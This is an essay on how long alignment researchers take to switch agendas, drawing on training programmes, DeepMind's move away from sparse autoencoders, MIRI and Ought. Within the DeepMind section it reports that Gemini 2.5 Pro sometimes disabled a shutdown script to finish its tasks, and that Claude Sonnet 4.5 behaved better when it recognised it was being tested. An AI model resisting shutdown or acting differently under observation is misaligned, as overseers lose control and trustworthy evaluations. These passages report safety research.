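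A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback. Nanda compares a mentor's advice to labelled training data, and suggests guessing what the mentor will say before asking. The mentor can answer within minutes, while research results might take months. But the mentor may be wrong, and in a young agenda there may not have been enough time to test anyone's judgment.

### Judgment that travels

Some kinds of judgment are useful in almost any empirical agenda. A researcher who has learned to design a proper control, compare a clever method with a simple one and look for bugs behind an exciting result will keep doing so after a switch. The most transferable habit is probably doubting one's own findings. Nanda warns in *My research process* that too little scepticism just feels like doing research, so people can lack this habit without knowing it.

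Knowing what to doubt depends much more on the subject. A member of the Canadian laser team saw that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said he noticed this only because of previous experience. Similarly, an evaluator whose test scores collapse overnight has to guess whether the model has changed or the test environment has broken, and guessing well takes experience of both. A newcomer with excellent general habits might slowly check everything, or spend months on the wrong detail, as the laboratory with the electrodes did.

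The division isn't sharp, because two subjects can share a technique. James Tuck, who first suggested using explosive lenses in the plutonium bomb, had worked on armour-piercing charges. MacKenzie also expects that people who design nuclear reactors learn a good deal about how neutrons behave in a weapon. Interpretability and evaluations overlap similarly, since both draw on familiarity with language models.

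### When old judgment misleads

Researchers who change fields can benefit from losing some of their old judgment, because it may be wrong in the new area. Before the first atomic bomb, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky argued that it would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical bomb. Physicists calculated that it would be at least a thousand times as powerful. Specialists can also be wrong about their own subject. Canadian researchers built the first TEA laser despite assurances that it could not possibly work, and a referee rejected their first article as not particularly interesting. Someone who had never absorbed the specialists' taste might have tried it sooner, which may be one reason outsiders sometimes do well.

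But researchers keep their old intuitions when they change agenda, and it can take months to learn which ones no longer work. The benefit of losing bad judgment therefore comes late, and only to researchers who notice that their judgment is bad, so it is a poor reason to expect an easy switch.

The physicists at Los Alamos lacked this kind of knowledge when they turned from nuclear physics to implosion, which is largely a matter of how materials flow under pressure. They were exceptionally talented, but their early work was too formal and mathematical. They got most of the simple intuitions they needed by talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist who had spent years on the subject.

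## How long newcomers to alignment subfields take

Training programmes give newcomers to alignment time with somebody who already knows the subject, roughly as Taylor did for the physicists at Los Alamos. The programmes' records and advice from experienced researchers are the most direct evidence on ramp-up in alignment. But most of this evidence covers only learning the basics or producing a first paper, which is well short of reaching the frontier.

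### Learning the basics

Nanda's September 2025 guide allows a full working month, about 200 hours, for learning the basics of interpretability. Under its plan, newcomers then spend a few weeks on throwaway projects before moving to sprints of one or two weeks. They drop a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. The May and June 2026 cohort spent a week on each of four subjects, the first optional, and a final week on projects. Participants rated their own skill out of 10 before and after the course, and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same standard alone.

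| Subject | Skill before | Skill after | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The participants' estimates add up to 9.6 weeks, so they thought four weeks of teaching had saved them more than five weeks. The estimates for fundamentals and interpretability total five weeks, close to Nanda's limit of a month. These two figures aren't fully independent, because Nanda sends newcomers to ARENA's exercises.

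These estimates are guesses about something the participants never tried. One participant said the course mainly supplied structure and motivation, while another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. Some got only about halfway through the interpretability exercises, so 2.4 weeks may not cover the whole syllabus. Two cohorts earlier, the estimate for interpretability was 3.5 weeks, and better AI assistants may explain part of the drop.

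A researcher moving between interpretability and evaluations already knows the fundamentals. On these figures, they would need a week or two to learn the basics of evaluations, or two or three weeks to learn those of interpretability, which is a tiny part of any plausible switching cost.

However, participants found that the evaluations week gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Newcomers seem to learn the tools quickly but take longer to learn to judge the quality of an evaluation, so evaluations could be the quickest of the three subfields to start in and still take a long time to master.

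### From the basics to a first paper

MATS is a fellowship, mostly in Berkeley and London, that matches newcomers with experienced researchers. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows work full-time on research for 10 to 12 weeks, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives more detail about an earlier cohort of 63 scholars. They did ten weeks of research, and 36 continued for another four months. MATS found that nearly all of them wanted the extension because after ten weeks they were only just building momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish.

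At a follow-up in December 2024, about 11 months after the programme began, roughly 75% of those who continued had published something, counting blog posts and code. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this figure in one place as a share of the whole group and in another as a share of those who had published, which would be about 43% of the whole group.

Halfway through the main programme, mentors judged that 43 of 56 scholars (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. This was probably a little optimistic, since a smaller share had any peer-reviewed paper after 11 months, even among those selected to continue. But some scholars may have had other plans, and conferences can take months to accept a paper.

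*Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of an unsigned set of analyses of MATS data, also suggests that publication usually comes after the main programme. About 12 of 33 survey respondents in the most recent cohort had published, compared with 22 of 30 in the previous cohort and 17 of 23 in the one before that. The groups are small, and engaged alumni were probably more likely to respond, but most alumni who publish seem to do so within the first year.

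Anthropic first planned for its Fellows Program to mentor 10 to 15 people for six months. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the program now lasts four months and requires strong Python programming but no doctorate, earlier papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic reports that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship.

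In an older announcement, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows had produced papers. Later fellows didn't necessarily do worse, because producing a paper isn't the same as publishing it, and the newer total may include people who have only just finished.

At LASR Labs, another London programme, teams of three or four must each write a paper. They spend one week choosing a project and twelve weeks on the research and writing, with an experienced supervisor. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort. But each paper takes 9 to 12 person-months, not counting the supervisor's time, so the programme doesn't show that one newcomer can write such a paper in three months.

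Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, reports that people totally new to interpretability can often publish at a top conference within a few months. That is faster than MATS's overall record would suggest. Possible reasons are Nanda's mentoring, the short feedback loops in interpretability, and an unusually demanding selection process.

The best evidence of how much time MATS saves comes from a 2024 survey of 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of those contacted. Ten per cent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Most respondents thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, in which case the time saved cannot be measured.

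The programmes also publish career outcomes. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. These figures depend on hiring and funding as well as skill, so they don't help much in estimating ramp-up time.

### Agendas that need more mathematics

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for systematic, theoretically grounded explanations of how neural networks behave. ARC takes fellows through MATS and wants people with a strong mathematical background. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

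Another MATS group works on the theory of agents. Its description says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. An applicant with little philosophical skill may not see which theorems would be useful, and one with little mathematical skill would probably struggle to prove them.

If the rule held exactly, a researcher with 90% of the mathematics and 30% of the philosophy would start at 27% of full productivity, and learning more mathematics would hardly help. The mentors are less strict and would consider someone with excellent philosophy and almost no mathematics. Still, someone switching to this agenda should probably work on their weaker skill first.

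Both descriptions list the skills that applicants need but not how long it takes to acquire them. Thomas Larsen, a MATS alumnus, had planned to study infra-Bayesianism on his own. This mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Larsen says he learned about alignment more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have under that plan. His comparison is about alignment in general, so it doesn't show how long the theory takes to learn.

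The main programme is about as long for theorists as for experimentalists, and the agent theory group aims to settle on a topic by the second week. This schedule is possible only because applicants already know the mathematics, often from several years at university. An interpretability researcher without that background would have to learn it as part of the switch. The same is probably true of singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn.

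Which subfield is quicker to enter depends heavily on the researcher's background. For a complexity theorist, it may be the proofs behind debate.

### How a switcher differs from a trainee

Programmes accept a small share of their applicants. ARENA had 571 applicants, of whom 27 started the course and 26 finished. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023-24. For summer 2026, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), from the same unsigned set of analyses, reports about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants, or roughly one in 18.

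Many participants have also learned a lot before the official start. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants had already worked or done research in AI safety. Nanda's applicants in winter 2023-24 had to spend about ten hours on a small open problem. Thirty of them then entered a month of remote training that ended in a two-week research sprint, and ten of those went on to the main programme.

Another 14 people followed the training without any chance of a place. They were free to complete the sprint but, as far as Rocket and colleagues know, none did. This suggests that the timetable of people who finish a programme is a poor guide for somebody fitting the learning around a job. The 14 may have been able to finish, but they had less reason to and may have had other work.

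An experienced alignment researcher has usually passed a demanding selection process too, so this matters less for a switcher than for an ordinary beginner. But it is hard to predict which researchers will do well. In three MATS cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Prediction was hard partly because MATS had already turned away most of the weak applicants, which left less variation to explain.

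Mentors also save trainees much of the work of finding a problem. In the largest group at MATS, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some out before giving their preferences. A switcher who joins an established team may get similar help. One who starts a new team has to choose a problem while still learning to recognize a good one, which LASR Labs says "often takes many years".

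This help takes up mentors' time. Scholars in winter 2023-24 reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. That is 5% to 7.5% of a 40-hour week for each scholar, not counting time spent reading drafts or thinking about the project. The model of switching assumes a tenth of a mentor's time, which seems reasonable given these figures. Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

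Newcomers can also publish a first paper long before they reach the frontier, since much of the judgment behind it may be their mentor's. In winter 2023-24, scholars' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points over the programme, on a 10-point scale where 5 means noticing when a project is stuck without necessarily finding a better direction, and 8 means usually finding fruitful directions independently. Even if the ratings are accurate, a scholar who began at 5 and improved by the average amount would have got less than halfway to 8.

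Failures are harder to find in these records. Only 18 of the 36 scholars in the MATS extension answered the follow-up questions, and a publication rate doesn't distinguish people who need more time to publish from those who have given up. People who never got into a programme don't appear. A team planning with these figures should therefore allow for some members being slow and others never becoming productive in the new agenda.

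Experienced researchers who switch subfields already know the alignment problem, can usually program, and may know people in the new subfield who will answer questions. Nanda expects researchers from other fields to learn interpretability faster than beginners, but to have to relearn at least some of their instincts.

Productive alignment researchers who change agendas also give up more than newcomers do, because the switch displaces alignment research they would otherwise have done. When Rocket and colleagues asked MATS scholars what they would have done without the programme, 24% said they would have done alignment research alone and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. The rest had other plans, such as technology jobs or classes, so the programme displaced no alignment research for most of the cohort.

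### Milestones by subfield

The final table includes three guesses of how long it takes to reach the frontier. Someone with a good mentor who moves between neighbouring experimental agendas could plausibly get there in six months, because selected newcomers have often published by then or soon afterwards. Eighteen months is plausible without a good mentor, because research results are slow to show whether a problem was well chosen.

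The same range of six to eighteen months seems reasonable for a mathematician who already has the background for a theoretical agenda. An experimental researcher who lacks it might first need one to two years of study, for a total of one and a half to three and a half years. These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Subfield | Milestone | Time | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
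| Interpretability | Basics | Up to 1 month | Advice (Nanda) |
| Interpretability | Basics, including neural network fundamentals | About 5 weeks alone | Participants' estimate (ARENA) |
| Interpretability | End of throwaway projects | 1.5 to 2 months | Advice (Nanda) |
| Interpretability | Top conference paper, with a mentor | A few months | Mentor's experience (Nanda) |
| Evaluations | Basics, for someone who knows the fundamentals | 1.3 weeks alone | Participants' estimate (ARENA) |
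| Several, mostly experimental | Paper by a supervised team of three or four | 13 weeks | Programme requirement (LASR Labs) |
| Several | Any published output, for scholars selected to continue | 75% within about 11 months | Measured, with an incomplete follow-up (MATS) |
| Interpretability, evaluations or experimental oversight | Frontier, from a neighbouring agenda | 6 to 18 months | Guess |
| Theory of agents, ARC's theory or proofs about debate | Frontier, with the mathematics already learned | 6 to 18 months | Guess |
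| Theory of agents, ARC's theory or proofs about debate | Frontier, without the mathematics | 1.5 to 3.5 years | Guess |

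## Alignment teams that changed agenda

A few established alignment teams have written about leaving work they had already put a lot of effort into. The most detailed account comes from Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then reduced that work in 2025. By the end of that year, it had also dropped its larger goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

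### What Google DeepMind invested in SAEs

In its first progress update, in early 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs.

An SAE turns x, the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at one point, into a much longer list, f(x). The entries of f(x), which researchers call latents, are the components that should each have a readable meaning. A second step uses the latents to rebuild the original activity as closely as possible, giving x̂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained each SAE to minimise

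‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Researchers can easily calculate both, but neither measures whether the latents are useful. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged at the time that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 family of open language models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many latents are active. Training them took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of model activity. Eight people built the collection with two advisers, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

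### A test on harmful requests

The team then tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in 2025.

The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds the results into a score. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with one or a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

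They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. The test set used two jailbreaks that were absent from the training prompts. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. An SAE probe that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

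Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because they had helped to clean the data. One of the most useful latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by spotting them. The team removed such clues before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe.

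*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes when data was scarce, labels were wrong, one class was rare or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find the flaws in the data. Two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

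The team didn't think its own result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups had found similar failures when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues also argued that a major advance should be easier to use. They made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, kept SAEs as a tool, and said they might return to the research.

### The wider change of direction

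In a job advertisement, Google DeepMind described a new group that would use models' internal activity to make its products safer. The group would start with Arthur Conmy, who helped build Gemma Scope, and one new hire, who would spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods. Conmy had already done the difficult engineering needed to read internal activity inside the software that runs Gemini, Google's main language model. Later projects could reuse that work, so part of the effort of changing direction was needed only once.

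Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its full change of agenda in December 2025, after moving towards it for about a year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a "proxy task" that can be measured on current models and tracks progress on the problem. They try the simplest methods first, and they set a deadline, usually two weeks, for work that starts from curiosity.

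In one investigation, the team did not need to look inside the network at all, let alone reverse engineer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

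### Losses and gains in the team's account

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team learned little about whether SAEs could make models interpretable in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the method. Nanda gave a similar account of the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. If all eight builders of Gemma Scope had spent those six months on SAEs, they would have spent four person-years in total, but the team hasn't published how people divided their time.

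The team blames its measure of success, because it kept reducing the error of its SAEs without knowing how much a smaller error mattered. This differs from ramp-up time as the model of switching defines it, because the researchers were already skilled enough to design better SAEs and build Gemma Scope, but they lacked a way to find out how valuable the agenda was. People who switch to a new agenda can make the same mistake if they choose a metric that improves quickly and treat the improvement as progress.

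Unlike the scientists whose laboratories burned down, the team lost few tools. It still uses SAEs when researchers don't know what to look for, and switches to simpler methods once they have a definite concept in mind. For example, researchers studying why models make things up came across latents that respond to whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Turning these latents up or down could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know. The team's software for reading and changing models' internal activity also remained useful because it wasn't specific to SAEs.

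Other people can use the SAEs too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) credits the first collection with enabling research on hallucinations, secret knowledge in models and training safer models. The new collection came out on 19 December 2025, well after the team had downgraded basic SAE research. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first, and covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that ARENA's teaching material will move to the new tools. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a study of what fine-tuning does to a model, includes Gemma Scope 2 in its technical background.

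The second release is evidence that the first had lasting value, but also that this value was fading, because SAEs trained on Gemma 2 cover a superseded family of models. The second release also makes the switch harder to date, because the team trained more than a trillion parameters' worth of interpretability tools after deprioritising SAE research. It had changed its main question but continued some of its old work.

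The most important claim for switching costs is that the team's "skills, tools and tastes" transferred well. The skills listed include working with models' internals, investigating one odd behaviour in depth and testing rival explanations. The team's next work provides some evidence for this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research connected with adding probes to the public version of Gemini. However, the paper thanks 15 people in another Google group for their work on adding the probes, so counting only the interpretability team's hours would understate the cost.

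Research taste seems to have transferred less completely than the announcement suggests. In the same document, the team admits that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards exciting and complicated techniques, which often leads to poor decisions. The team also no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. The researchers had to notice and correct these old intuitions.

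The new direction also became more attractive because the models had changed. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic then measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Earlier models rarely recognised tests, so nobody could have done the experiment on them.

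More capable models also make some old methods less useful. Google DeepMind points out that most interpretability methods assume a single pass through the network, whereas newer models write out long chains of reasoning, choosing each word partly at random. The team has supervised work on new methods, such as rerunning a model 100 times from just before and just after one sentence of its reasoning to measure how much that sentence affects the answer. A team that had stayed with the old agenda would have had to adapt to these models too, so some of the loss came from progress in AI rather than the switch.

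### What the team did not measure

The team has not published a measure of the output it lost by changing agenda. Its later papers show that it remained productive, but not what it would have produced without the change. In June 2026 Engels and others on the team, now called Language Model Interpretability, published another paper. Five of the people who wrote it were also among the ten who wrote the Gemma Scope paper. Keeping experienced people probably reduced the output lost to the change.

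The missing figure, starting productivity, matters a lot because the statement that skills "transfer well" could describe a team that starts at 80% of full productivity or one that starts at 40%. If the new direction is 30% more valuable (v = 1.3), the ramp-up constant is three months and new tools take one month, the first team breaks even after about five and a half months and the second after about eleven.

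### The case against the change

Critics mostly question whether the new direction is better and say less about the cost of switching to it. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, compares the pragmatic approach to making spectacles in seventeenth-century Venice (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Spectacles were very useful, but Galileo learned far more by pointing Venetian lenses at the sky, with no practical purpose. Bau argues that AI offers a similar chance to find out what thinking is, and that researchers should keep doing long-term science. A reader replied that Galileo was working on the big questions of his day and wasn't just idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text, which brings the example closer to the exploratory projects that DeepMind still allows.

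Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that methods nobody fully understands may fail without warning on future AI systems. Gao also argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao accepts that the comparison is harder to make because the group used small models trained specifically to be easy to understand.

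One commenter on the DeepMind announcement objected more broadly that asking in advance how research will have an impact discourages major discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have answered that question. Another thought the change was overdue and that the disappointing results of mechanistic interpretability had been entirely foreseeable.

DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue it. But it thinks the next researcher to choose a project would usually do more good with the pragmatic approach. The disagreement depends partly on how much time people expect to have. The team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years. Someone who expects several decades has more reason to stay with the ambitious agenda.

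Gao's argument also suggests a harm that falls on the whole field rather than on any single team. If most of the people who know how to reverse-engineer networks stop doing it, their skills will fade, and restarting the work will be slower. That risk is smaller while OpenAI and others continue the work.

### MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made a much larger change in 2017, when it added a second programme to the work on the mathematical theory of agents it was known for. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, described the new programme in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The researchers wanted a way to build systems that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to current methods of training neural networks. MIRI recruited programmers for the programme, including Edward Kmett, well known for his work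 in the programming language Haskell, and kept the results private by default. Its work on the theory of agents continued.

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported limited progress on the programme, which had lasted between three and four years. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

That outcome could mean the approach was poor (a low v) or the researchers needed longer to master it (a high τ), and MIRI's account isn't enough to tell which. Nobody outside MIRI was working on the same programme, so its researchers had no specialists to learn from. MIRI also kept the work private, which made it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes or reuse it. DeepMind, by contrast, could test SAEs against established methods, and other groups were publishing results on the same question.

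In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI had concluded that technical alignment work was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its agent theory researchers left later that year. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Their earlier arguments about the dangers of AI were useful in the new work, but MIRI's private code probably wasn't.

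Three years passed between MIRI's admission of limited progress and its new priorities. MIRI did other work in that time, but it was also looking for a plan it believed in. In the model of switching, researchers already know which agenda they are moving to, so the model has no term for this search. A team that abandons an agenda before finding a better one should include the time it expects to spend searching in its estimate.

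### Ought

Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, kept its central idea but changed almost everything else. Its early work was on factored cognition, which means splitting a hard problem into small pieces that people can solve without seeing the whole. If this works, people might be able to supervise a powerful AI system by checking steps they understand. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues reported experiments in which participants judged individual steps of an argument.

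Such experiments are slow because people need instructions, time and pay. Language models were becoming good enough to do some of the small tasks instead, and in 2020 Ought introduced Elicit, a forecasting tool at first. By 2022 it had become a research assistant that found and summarised scientific papers. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought's leaders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, presented Elicit as a way to develop AI systems that people supervise step by step, not just by their final results.

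Ought reused its idea of dividing up reasoning but dropped the experiments with human participants. Saunders left and later worked at OpenAI. In September 2023 Elicit became a separate company, led by Stuhlmüller and Byun, with $9 million in funding.

Ought's knowledge carried over well, but it is harder to judge how much the new work helps alignment. As with the overskilled worker, s may have been high and v low. A company has to build what its customers want, and many customers would be happy with accurate summaries however the software produced them. User growth would show that Elicit is a good product, but not that Ought's move made AI safer.

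### Accounts written by the people who switched

Members of all three organisations wrote these accounts and had reasons to present their decisions as sensible. DeepMind also used its announcement to invite other researchers to adopt its approach, while posts by non-profits help them attract donors and staff. Even an admission of failure can be self-serving. For example, the DeepMind team's description of early 2024 as unproductive makes its decision to leave SAEs look better. MIRI's 2020 admission of failure is more convincing because MIRI had no successful new programme to promote.

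Documents written before a change are a useful check on memory. The Gemma Scope paper shows that the DeepMind team already doubted its measures of quality in 2024. Nanda expressed lower expectations for interpretability in Wiblin's July 2025 interview, months before the announcement. But the Claude example that opens the announcement can't have caused the team to downgrade SAE research, because the model came out after that decision. The team says in a footnote to the announcement that its real reasons came from many projects.

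Teams that broke up during a change of agenda, or regretted it, are also probably less likely to publish a long explanation. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement thanked Nanda because "Most people pivot quietly." The three organisations' published accounts therefore can't show how often a switch succeeds.

They are more reliable on concrete matters, such as when work stopped, which tools the team released and who left. They can also show switching costs that a simple model omits, such as MIRI's search for a new plan or the help DeepMind's researchers needed from another group. But none of the three organisations appears to have published a forecast of how long its change would take or how much output it would lose, so readers cannot check how well they predicted either.

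## Experiments on predicting learning time and on learning with AI tools

Psychologists have often asked people to predict how long a task would take and then recorded how long it took. Most of the subjects were students doing ordinary coursework, so the results are only indirect evidence about changing research agendas. But they show which way the errors usually go, and some of the experiments suggest why.

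### Students who predicted when they would finish

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis and asked when they would submit it. The 33 who eventually submitted had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5, or 64% longer. The other four hadn't finished two semesters later, so the average delay for the whole group was longer. The students had also given a date assuming everything went as badly as it could, and more than half missed that date too.

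The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Forecasts can still be informative, since students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. A team comparing two possible switches might correctly guess which will be quicker and still badly underestimate both.

Buehler and colleagues had 78 other students say their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the assignment and 1% were about past problems. The students could remember missing earlier dates, but they attributed their own lateness to temporary causes more than they did a friend's.

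A plan for switching agendas is likely to have the same gap. It can list the papers to read and the first experiment to run, but not the three weeks that will be spent fixing an unforeseen bug.

The size of the bias varies a lot. The students who talked aloud and finished had forecast 6.0 days on average and took 7.1. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites underestimates for personal, academic and work tasks. Switching agendas is a long task, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), who reviewed this research in *From Origami to Software Development*, found that underestimation is more typical of long tasks, while people often overestimate short ones.

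People may make optimistic predictions partly to impress others. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone (2006), in *The Social Implications of Planning*, found that the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously. The wish to impress can't be the whole explanation, because students in one of the 1994 experiments were just as optimistic when they knew that researchers would check their accuracy. Still, a researcher who gives a forecast to a funder has more to gain from optimism than a student who gives one by telephone.

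The thesis students were also near the end of work they understood. Someone about to enter a new agenda has to predict how long it will take to learn things they may not know exist, so I expect their errors to be larger.

### Experts who predicted how long novices would need

A specialist in the new agenda may underestimate how long a newcomer will need to learn it. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) had people with different amounts of experience predict how long novices would need to learn a task on a mobile phone. The experts guessed about 13 minutes, but the novices took around half an hour. People with intermediate experience made the most accurate predictions. Prompts meant to remind experts of the difficulties did little to improve their estimates.

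*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* describes four experiments on a simpler version of the problem. Participants studied trivia questions and estimated what share of novices would know the answers, but their own knowledge distorted their estimates.

A weighted average captures the idea:

guess = wE + (1 − w)N

E is the time the expert would need now, N is the time the newcomer will need, and w is how much the expert's own knowledge influences the guess. Suppose an expert could set up a sound experiment in two weeks and a newcomer will need twelve. If w is 0.5, the expert will guess seven weeks.

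Outsiders can also overestimate, as observers did in the last of the 1994 experiments when predicting how long another student would take to finish an assignment. They knew little about the student's plans, and the assignment didn't require any skill that they had and the student lacked. A specialist may therefore underestimate how long a switch will take, while a friend who knows nothing about the new agenda may overestimate it.

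### Feeling able after watching or reading

Someone considering a switch mostly sees other people's finished work. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments with more than 2,000 participants on how watching a skill affects people's confidence that they can perform it. In one, people who watched a short video of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes 20 times were more confident that they could do the trick than people who watched it once.

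In another experiment, participants watched a video of someone throwing a dart and then threw one themselves. Watching the video repeatedly raised the scores they predicted but not the scores they got. A little hands-on experience reduced this overconfidence, as people who had watched a juggler became less sure of their progress once they held the pins.

Jordan and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect with a much harder skill. People who watched a short video of pilots landing a plane became more confident that they could land one, although the video didn't show what the pilots did with the controls. The study didn't test whether they could, so it supports the finding about confidence but adds no evidence about performance. Darts and juggling are also physical skills, and reading a research paper probably teaches more than watching someone throw darts, because a paper states some of its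 reasoning.

People can overrate how well they understand why something works. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After participants wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, they rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. The effect was much weaker or absent for facts, film plots and procedures such as baking biscuits, so it seems to be specific to explanations of why things work. A researcher switching to debate who has read ten papers on it may judge correctly whether they could run the protocol, but still overrate how well they understand why it should produce true answers.

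Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people to explain how political policies work made them feel less knowledgeable and moderated their opinions. When Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments, people again felt less knowledgeable, but their opinions didn't change. Researchers who find out that they understand less than they thought may not revise their plans either.

### How the errors combine

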